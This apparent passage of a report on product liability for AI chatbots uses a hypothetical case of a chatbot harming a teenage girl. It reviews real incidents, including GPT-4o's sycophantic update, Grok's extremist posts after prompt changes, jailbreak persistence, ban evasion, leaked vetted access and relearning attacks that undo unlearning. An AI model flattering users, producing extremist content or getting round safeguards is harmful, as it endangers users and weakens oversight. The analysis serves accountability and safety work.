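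Models also follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer, although most of the evidence concerns style or format rules that a user sets at the start, not safety rules in a system prompt. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them open, in conversations of 50 turns. Accuracy on a single rule fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last, and by up to 12% for the best model. When users added rules one at a time, up to three, accuracy fell by 63%. One possible explanation, reported in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the original instruction carries less weight as the rest of the text grows.

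Models follow standing rules more reliably in shorter conversations. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found that seven models met both the standing rule and the immediate request about 91% of the time at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12, though one model's rate fell by ten points. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked. So even if Studybell's chatbot can repeat the new sentence, that doesn't show that the chatbot will follow it.

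A persistent user makes matters worse. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested, without relying on a system prompt, whether models kept refusing harmful requests. On one request, the open model GPT-OSS-20B replied safely 46% of the time at the end of the shorter conversations and 28% of the time in the longer ones. The girl in the Studybell example wasn't attacking the model, but a distressed teenager who keeps asking for an hour may put similar pressure on it.

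### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI has used a prompt edit and a weight-level change to address the same fault, one day apart. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

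The fault was in the model's weights, which OpenAI had trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the model.

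Staff monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", in the company's words. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

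In its account, OpenAI gives no figure for how much flattery the edit removed and doesn't say what changed in the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt text from before and after the fix. The software developer Simon Willison believes that OpenAI removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but the company hasn't confirmed this. If he is right, part of the fix was to delete an instruction that had made the problem worse.

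At best, the edit reduced the harm for a day or so while OpenAI prepared the real fix. That was still worth doing, given the number of users. But OpenAI evidently didn't think the edit was enough, and a provider that stopped there would have to explain why it did less than OpenAI.

The episode also shows that a weight-level change can be quick. OpenAI didn't have to retrain anything, because it already had the earlier weights and had deployed them publicly. A provider in that position can't easily argue that editing the system prompt was its only quick option, and a claimant could cite the earlier version as a safer design that already existed.

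### Grok's extremist posts, May and July 2025

Prompt changes were part of the cause of harmful output from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it answers users publicly. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt for those replies so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month.

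xAI called the change unauthorised and said that the person who made it had got round its code review. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts on the software site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, xAI had also blamed an unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

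The next failure came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software upstream of the chatbot restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted other people's posts. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then paused Grok's replies, removed the old code, reorganised the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

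KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the apology of 12 July, in which xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, according to Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A claimant's lawyer would present the two statements together. They may both be true, because an instruction can trigger behaviour that the weights make possible. If so, deleting the instruction removes one trigger but leaves the model's underlying tendency in place.

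Grok 4, which xAI launched that month, soon had problems too. When users asked its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. On 15 July xAI announced that it had "tweaked the prompts". According to Willison (2025), the main addition was an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

xAI's public record of its prompts was incomplete. One of the instructions xAI blamed for the July posts described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text doesn't appear in the history of prompts xAI had published since May. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the published version could differ from the one in use. A regulator who relied on GitHub to check xAI's promises would have missed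 the instruction.

### A design change or an instruction?

Editing a system prompt is better seen as changing the product's design than as revising its manual. A defendant might want a court to treat the prompt like a manual because both contain instructions. But a manual or a warning addresses the person at risk, who can act on it, while the girl never sees Studybell's system prompt. The company writes the prompt, attaches it to every conversation and uses it to determine what the product does. The prompt also seems to fit the EU directive's definition of a component about as well as a classifier does.

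A system-prompt change is less dependable than other design changes, such as a guard that always covers a saw blade, because it only changes how often the model produces a certain kind of reply. For a court deciding whether the product was safe enough, the size of that effect matters more than whether the edit is called a design change.

If a prompt is part of the design, a better prompt can be the reasonable alternative design that many US states require a claimant to show. The girl's parents could ask an expert to rerun her conversation several hundred times with the missing sentence and several hundred times without it, then compare the number of harmful replies. Few product cases allow such a cheap experiment. Studybell could run the same experiment to show that the sentence would have made no difference. Either side would need the same model weights and the exact prompt of 3 March, which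 is one reason for a company to keep both.

Suppose instead that Studybell had edited the prompt in February to make the chatbot warmer, and that this edit led to the harmful reply. In Europe, the company could not use the defence that the defect arose after launch, because it controlled the software. Blaming an employee who acted without permission would not protect it from strict liability, and in a negligence case the parents would ask why one person could make the change alone. By July 2025, xAI had already had two warnings about its control over prompts.

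If a court order or settlement requires a particular line in the system prompt, the provider can still delete it in minutes, and people outside the company may not notice. The provider can also quietly replace the model's weights on its own servers, but that usually takes more people and more work. A requirement to include specific wording is therefore hard to enforce unless the company must also keep records and let someone inspect them.

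### Controls that make an edit credible

Even a harmless-looking edit needs testing. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that changing only the prompt, to urge AI agents to complete their tasks, raised the rate of rule violations among open models from 38.9% to 68.8%. One commercial model went from breaking no rules to breaking them in 27.1% of cases.

Testing can also miss problems caused by a prompt change. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to shorten the model's messages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it. Nobody was in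 danger, but the same kind of mistake could weaken a safety instruction.

Anthropic responded with a useful set of controls. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make changes easier to review and audit. If a change might reduce the model's intelligence, Anthropic releases it gradually and allows time for problems to appear.

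For a safety fix, Studybell would also need to test long conversations and messages written the way teenagers write, and to count how often the new sentence makes the chatbot refuse ordinary questions about literature or health. The software should block any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, since xAI's experience shows that an employee can get round a review. It should also automatically record which prompt was in use, with which model and when, because a log updated by hand can be wrong for the day of an incident.

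Tests and gradual releases slow down a prompt edit, whose main advantage is speed. Studybell could reasonably add an emergency sentence to the live prompt on the evening of 3 March after a few quick checks and run the full tests overnight. If the chatbot still gave harmful advice in one test conversation out of fifty, the company would know by the morning of 4 March that the sentence wasn't enough.

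## Limits on use: rate limits, age limits, regional blocks and restricted tiers

Classifiers and system prompts act on what passes between the user and the model. Studybell could also limit who uses its chatbot and how much. To compare such limits, it helps to split the expected harm into four parts:

expected harm ≈ people exposed × attempts per person × chance that an attempt produces harmful output × harm each time it does.

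Filters and prompts lower the third term, while rate limits and bans lower the second. Age checks lower the first term for children, and regional blocks lower it for one country. Vetting is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Multiplying the terms gives only an approximate result because they affect one another. For example, people who get few attempts may choose them more carefully.

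### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given time. An attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of getting past a classifier with a 0.5% bypass rate. At ten messages a day, those attempts would take two weeks instead of an afternoon. But a pupil may need fifty messages to get through an evening's algebra, so Studybell would do better to count only the messages its classifier flags and slow the account down after the third flagged message.

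Delaying misuse is most useful if someone is monitoring for it. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it wanted any remaining jailbreaks to be "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

Many limits have little to do with safety. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, after which they had to buy credits. An attacker can get past that kind of limit by paying, and the same is true of the paywall X put around Grok's image editing. A provider that presents such a limit as a safety measure will have to explain how it chose the number.

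A ban ends the attempts from one account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the account banned with probability *b*, and otherwise leads to another try. The chance of success before the ban is then *p* / (*p* + *b*). With *p* at 0.5% and *b* at 5%, that is about 9%, whereas an attacker who was never banned and kept trying would be certain to succeed eventually. But if the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%. Much of a ban's value therefore depends on whether the provider can recognise the same person coming back.

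OpenAI failed to keep a banned user off ChatGPT in a case that ended in a mass killing. In June 2025 its automated system flagged an account, which the company closed after human review. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI wrote that it had not told the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to CP24 (2026), she had somehow got past the system for stopping banned users from opening new accounts, and OpenAI found her second account only after the police named her. It promised to get better at detecting such evasion. The ban failed whether or not the second account played any part in the attack. A claimant can also use a ban as evidence that the company had noticed a problem by that date.

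None of this would have helped the girl in the Studybell example, who sent one plain request. A time limit might help other children, since some models refuse less reliably as a conversation goes on.

### Age limits

An age limit works best for a product that is especially dangerous to children but has mostly adult users. Studybell can't use one, because its customers are schoolchildren.

Character.AI, the service at issue in the Garcia case, lets people talk with invented characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company decided in October 2025 to end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company capped teenagers' chats at two hours a day during the transition and planned to lower the cap over the following weeks. It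 promised them tools for making videos and stories with the characters instead. It planned to identify users under 18 by combining its own model with outside services such as Persona, an identity-checking company.

Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force since 25 November 2025. That confirms the rule, but its effect on teenagers depends on how many still chat by passing as adults and on what the others do instead, since some may have moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Character.AI would need figures for both groups to rely on the ban as an adequate fix. The speed of the change could also help teenagers who say the service harmed them earlier.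 The company gave itself 27 days to remove open-ended chat for minors, so it will find it hard to argue that a version without it was not feasible.

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more restricted version. In January 2026, it began estimating whether each consumer account belonged to someone under 18, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder reports that the system looks at the hours when people use ChatGPT, how long the account has been active and the age they gave when signing up. If it classes the user as a minor, ChatGPT blocks depictions of self-harm, sexual roleplay, graphic violence and content about extreme beauty standards, among other things. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age with a selfie. When OpenAI first announced its plans, it also said that it might ask some users for an identity document, which it conceded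 was "a privacy compromise for adults", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for its age prediction. Even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many people. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its age check catches 90% of the minors while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. It would leave 100,000 minors in the adult version and put 450,000 adults in the teenage one. The adults can correct the mistake by taking a selfie, but the minors have no reason to correct it.

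Minors whom the system mistakes for adults may be worse off than before the age check existed. The Decoder notes that age prediction followed OpenAI's decision to allow adults some previously restricted content. These minors could then see material that ChatGPT used to block for everyone. An expert assessing such a scheme should therefore count this harm as well as the protection for other minors.

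The prediction can also change. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account may move from the adult version to the teenage one and stay there until its holder proves they are 18 or older. A move the other way can disrupt parental controls. If ChatGPT starts treating a fifteen-year-old as an adult, OpenAI advises the parents to talk to the child about verifying their age. The parents can't verify it themselves, and they may need to relink their account to the child's afterward. These protections therefore depend partly on the cooperation of a teenager who may not want them.

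A correct estimate of the account holder's age doesn't help if someone else is using the account. A girl who borrows her father's account appears to be his age, and the account's history mostly reflects his habits. She could also use another company's app that runs on the same model without an age check.

### Regional blocks

A regional block denies access to people whose internet address, phone number or payment card places them in a particular country. Legal powers stop at borders, so if an Italian regulator objected to Studybell's chatbot, the company might satisfy the regulator by blocking Italy, without making the chatbot any safer. Pupils in Austria would face the same danger as before, even though the company now had the regulator's complaint on file. Users can also get round a check on internet addresses with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

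In June 2026, the American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how awkward it can be to restrict use by nationality instead of location. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't determine citizenship from an internet address and had no reliable way to check it in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them. When the controls ended, it announced a date for reopening its own services, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for theirs. Any limit on use has to cover each of these routes, because users who can't get in through one will try another.

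### Vetted tiers for hacking

A security engineer and a thief may send a model the same request, such as asking it to find a flaw in a program and prove that someone could exploit it. No classifier can reliably tell them apart by the text alone. A provider that checks who is asking has more information, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI built their safeguards against hacking partly around such checks.

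In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the programme began with about 50 partners and that Anthropic later announced an expansion to some 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In June, Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the hacking filters. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the hacking filters on. In November, Fable and Mythos were still the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

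OpenAI started its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April the company was relying less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In August OpenAI announced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table compares them with the three tiers that Anthropic has offered since October, as described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

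| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds | Same weights as the public model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Yes |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Yes |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Yes |
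| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work without the usual filters | Yes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced work | Exploit development and security testing with fewer refusals | No |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models completed advanced hacking requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, as in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further, partly to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the public model's refusals on these requests therefore came from its weights. Filters probably matter more against people who use jailbreaks to overcome the trained refusals, and on routine defensive work that the model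 would do without them.

OpenAI's most permissive tier therefore depends on a change to the model's weights that was made to loosen the model, not to make it safer. Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos with filters and account settings, so an error in the access software could give a member of the public the Mythos version. With its Astra model, OpenAI also refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. In September, shortly before the release, it planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking work before opening that use to Daybreak Blue.

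### How vetted access leaks

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's first restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems.

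Checking customers' identities would not have stopped this group, because part of its access came through a supplier. Later rules are meant to make approved accounts harder to steal or share. Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team tier must attest that they run background checks, use organisation-controlled devices and replace their access keys at least every seven days. If an organisation exceeds the tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

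An approved company could also pass on the capability by building it into a product. OpenAI has barred members of Trusted Access from extending their access to customers, though by August it was letting some Daybreak members put the models into security products. Anthropic approves such products one at a time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people prompt the model directly. A customer who receives only a finished patch can't ask for an attack. The argument seems right for narrow tools, provided nothing the customer submits, such as code to be scanned, can contain hidden instructions to the model.

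### Is restriction the strongest external safeguard?

A classifier has to judge every message and will get some wrong, but if a provider locks an account or suspends a service, the affected users' messages never reach the model. A restriction can also cover everyone at once, as Anthropic's suspension did in June. On this argument, restriction is the strongest safeguard available without changing the weights, because the most complete restriction amounts to withdrawing the product. However, it works only while the provider controls access, and the provider can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

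Unless a provider withdraws a product completely, restricting it can move risk to the people who keep access. Suppose a filtered model has a million users, 1,000 of them want to misuse it, and 1% of those get past the filter. That makes ten successful misusers. If the provider also gives an unfiltered version to 10,000 vetted users, and one in a thousand is dishonest or has had their account stolen, that adds ten more, none of whom needs a jailbreak. To make up for turning the filters off, vetting has to make would-be misusers much rarer than they are among the public. Age limits have a similar weakness, because a distressed nineteen-year-old can still use the version that the company considered too dangerous for a seventeen-year-old.

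Restrictions also hurt people who would have used the product well. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Criminals, meanwhile, may get similar help from another model. Anthropic has defended its limited release as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get comparable models. That is a good reason for a temporary restriction, but it weakens as those models appear, and the excluded defenders still lack access.

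The same reasoning favours a short suspension for Studybell. The company could have switched its chatbot off on the evening of 3 March and reopened it on 20 March with the new classifier. Pupils would have lost seventeen days of homework help, which matters in exam season, but they would still have had teachers and textbooks. A court could easily consider that loss acceptable to avoid a second injury. Studybell would have had a better reason to stay open if it had added the emergency sentence to the system prompt, tested it overnight and found that harmful replies had become very rare.

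## Changing the weights: what retraining and unlearning add

A filter, a new prompt or a locked account leaves Studybell's model just as capable of writing the reply that hurt the girl. To change that, the company has to change the weights. It could train the model further on better replies, try to remove what it learned about a subject, train a new model on cleaner data, or go back to an earlier version. Going back can take as little as a day, while training a new model means paying for most of the development again.

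### Safety fine-tuning

The usual choice is safety fine-tuning, which teaches an already trained model to respond differently. Staff collect requests and write the replies they want. Training software then adjusts the weights in small steps to make those replies more likely. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to favour replies that score well. Engineers can adjust every weight or, to use less computing power, freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones.

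Studybell would need messages written the way distressed teenagers write, with replies that offer help and leave out the harmful advice. It would also need ordinary questions about literature and health, so the model doesn't learn to refuse them. On a mid-sized model, the training run may take only hours or days. Most of the time and money goes into writing the examples and checking the result, which can take weeks.

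Engineers test the result by giving the old and new models messages kept out of the training data and counting each model's harmful replies and needless refusals. The improvement can be large, as it was when OpenAI retrained GPT-5-Mini. Engineers then have to retest everything else the chatbot does, because training can also cause unintended faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Some developers keep safety training partly separate from capability training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one copy of the model for capability and another for safety, then using both as teachers for the final model. If a safety problem appears later, a developer using this method may be able to retrain only the safety teacher, though the final model would still have to learn from both teachers again.

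Fine-tuning leaves most of what the model knows in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes the argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Later training can remove the wrapper, even by accident. In *DataShield* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several open models on public collections of ordinary instructions. One collection, Alpaca, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen 2.5. If Studybell fine-tunes its model in May to explain algebra better, it can't assume that the safety training from March has survived, so it has to run the safety tests again.

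### Unlearning, and whether the knowledge comes back

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. Engineers assemble a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of text on everything the model should still handle. They adjust the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set but as well as before on the retain set. One group of methods runs training in reverse on the forget set. Another, called circuit breaking, changes the internal signals that dangerous text produces, which disrupts the model's processing of that text.

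Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, but it can also weaken the model's knowledge of related subjects. A model that has unlearned dangerous virology may also get worse at explaining vaccines. To test whether a model has unlearned dangerous science, researchers usually use WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and hacking. Each question has four options, so a model that scores about 25% is doing no better than guessing.

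A model with a low score no longer picks the right answers, but it may still have the knowledge. Researchers test for this with a "relearning attack", in which they train the model a little more and see whether its score rises faster than that of a model learning the subject for the first time.

Unlearned knowledge often comes back with further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) trained unlearned models for 200 steps of eight examples each, a very small amount of training, and nearly all of the biology score came back. With older methods, it came back even when the training text was Wikipedia articles with no special connection to dangerous biology. The paper's own method, K-FADE, held up best against the Wikipedia text but failed after training on related biology papers.

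*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten material to below 40%, compared with 35% for guessing. Accuracy rose above 45% after one training pass through similar but different text, and reached about 50% after five. With the paper's proposed method, it stayed below 40% throughout.

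Other recent methods also do better than the older ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that most methods are fragile because they mainly change the strongest patterns in the model's internal signals, which further training quickly restores. Changes to the weaker patterns last longer, so the paper's method targets those. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resists relearning better than older ones but falls short of a model retrained without the data. In *BLADE* (2026), however, the new method and a strong rival both became less effective after a single training pass over the forgotten material. In each case the developers chose the attack used to test their own method, so a court should want results from someone who was trying to make the method fail.

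The knowledge can also return without an attacker. *KUDA* (2026) notes that researchers have restored supposedly removed information by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Companies often do this to make models cheaper to run. Studybell could pass its unlearning test in April and undo the result in June by quantising the model to reduce its server bill. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

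These results don't show that a pupil could bring the knowledge back by typing into Studybell's app, because a relearning attack requires a copy of the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. An expert who cites them against a hosted chatbot should explain who could carry out the extra training. If only the provider can, the main danger is its own updates, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests a precaution that takes little computation. The provider can save the change that K-FADE made to the weights and add it again after each round of fine-tuning.

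### Removing information and suppressing output

A provider that says it has "removed" something from a model may be overstating what it has done. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people call unlearning. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the weights, while suppression means that the product is less likely to produce certain output.

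The surest way to remove information is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress output, and some writers count output filters as unlearning. On this view, adjusting the weights to "unlearn" a subject is closer to filtering than the word suggests, because the model may still contain the information either way.

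Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. A model can combine harmless facts into harmful ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that the formulas for some toxic molecules follow from high-school chemistry, which a developer can hardly delete entirely. They also describe an image generator whose developers had left unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data. It could still draw something very like him because it had learned from people's own photographs. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt, and the model can then use it as though it had never been removed.

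Suppression often matters most for a safety claim. The girl's parents care whether the chatbot gave her the advice, and care little whether the information is still in the weights. Bogen and colleagues think the same is true of many legal disputes about AI output. They suggest that judges and regulators ask whether the developer took reasonable steps, since no method gives perfect results. That standard helps providers that rely on filters, but it applies equally to those that rely on unlearning, who would have to show that they tested for relearning and quantisation before claiming success.

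### Filtering the data and training again

Bogen and colleagues doubt that developers can sensibly define which knowledge is dangerous, but an experiment on one narrow subject has shown that a rough definition can work quite well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers from the research group EleutherAI and from AISI, tested whether keeping text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data prevents the model from learning about it.

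The researchers started with 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon and used a language model to list the key terms. Software then checked every document in the training collection and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of those terms. The strictest version discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final part of the training data and put the harmless ones back. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

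The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. On the harder form of the biology test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, gave similar results, so the extra work of training a new model brought little benefit on ordinary tests.

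The difference appeared when the researchers attacked the weights by training each model on the dangerous documents for about 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models largely withstood this, whereas circuit breaking failed more than ten times sooner. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge.

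An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $136 at a rental price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many and that an attacker who can manage 100 could probably manage thousands more. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder. The WMDP documents and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

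Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data fails as a protection if the model can look that knowledge up. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. A filtered model with a web search tool would therefore still need an external safeguard on what the search returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could benefit hosted models, because a provider could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for vetted users.

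Filtering training data might work better for larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of different sizes. They removed individual tokens, which did less harm to other knowledge than removing whole documents. The effect of filtering grew with model size. Their largest filtered model would have needed roughly 7,000 times as much compute to do as well on medical text as an unfiltered model. They could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions.

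These results concern a model's knowledge, but much of what went wrong at Studybell was the model's behaviour. Two other teams, whose work O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removed toxic and harmful text from the training data. After safety fine-tuning, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. One explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. A chatbot trained without any text about suicide might fail to recognise a suicidal child. Studybell might safely remove detailed descriptions of suicide methods from its data, but it would need to keep text about distress and how people respond to it.

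Retraining also takes months and, for the largest models, costs more than most companies can afford. A provider will usually filter data for its next model and rely on something else in the meantime. "We filter our training data" can also describe very different practices. Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal details, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had tested the effect. Without those details, a court can't tell whether the filtering had anything to do with the injury.

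### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data late

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported the effects of removing dangerous training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model whose weights it was preparing to release for anyone to download. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model became better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

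Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the removed data. Each model got a short hint, the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
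| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. AISI's later tests also suggest that the model retains considerable ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed comparably to Anthropic's restricted hacking model from June on three simulated networks.

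The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept what K3 had already learned about hacking. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A provider that says it removed dangerous data should therefore specify when in training it did so and how much of the dangerous ability comes from knowledge it left in.

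Moonshot defended releasing the weights by saying that it did not want an open model to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that it believed K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. The company deserves credit for publishing the comparison. An expert witness would want the same kind of test, with and without the fix, for any safeguard at issue in a lawsuit, but few companies publish one.

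### Going back to an earlier model

If an update introduced a fault, the provider can restore the earlier weights. Engineers first confirm that the old version doesn't have the fault, then move users to it in stages while watching for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. The main burden is keeping old versions in working order and having enough computing capacity to run one at short notice.

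A rollback is comparatively easy to test because the provider can give both versions the same messages and has records of how the old one behaved with real users. But those records may not cover new uses, and the old version may have faults that the update fixed. A rollback can also affect the external safeguards, since a probe trained for the new weights may give wrong readings on the old model. Studybell would have to restore the old version's probe too, and probably its system prompt.

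A rollback can't help if every version of the model has the fault. If Studybell's model would have given the girl the same advice at launch, the company has no safe version to return to. The parents' lawyers can find out whether a safe version existed only if the company kept the old weights.

### Once other people have the weights

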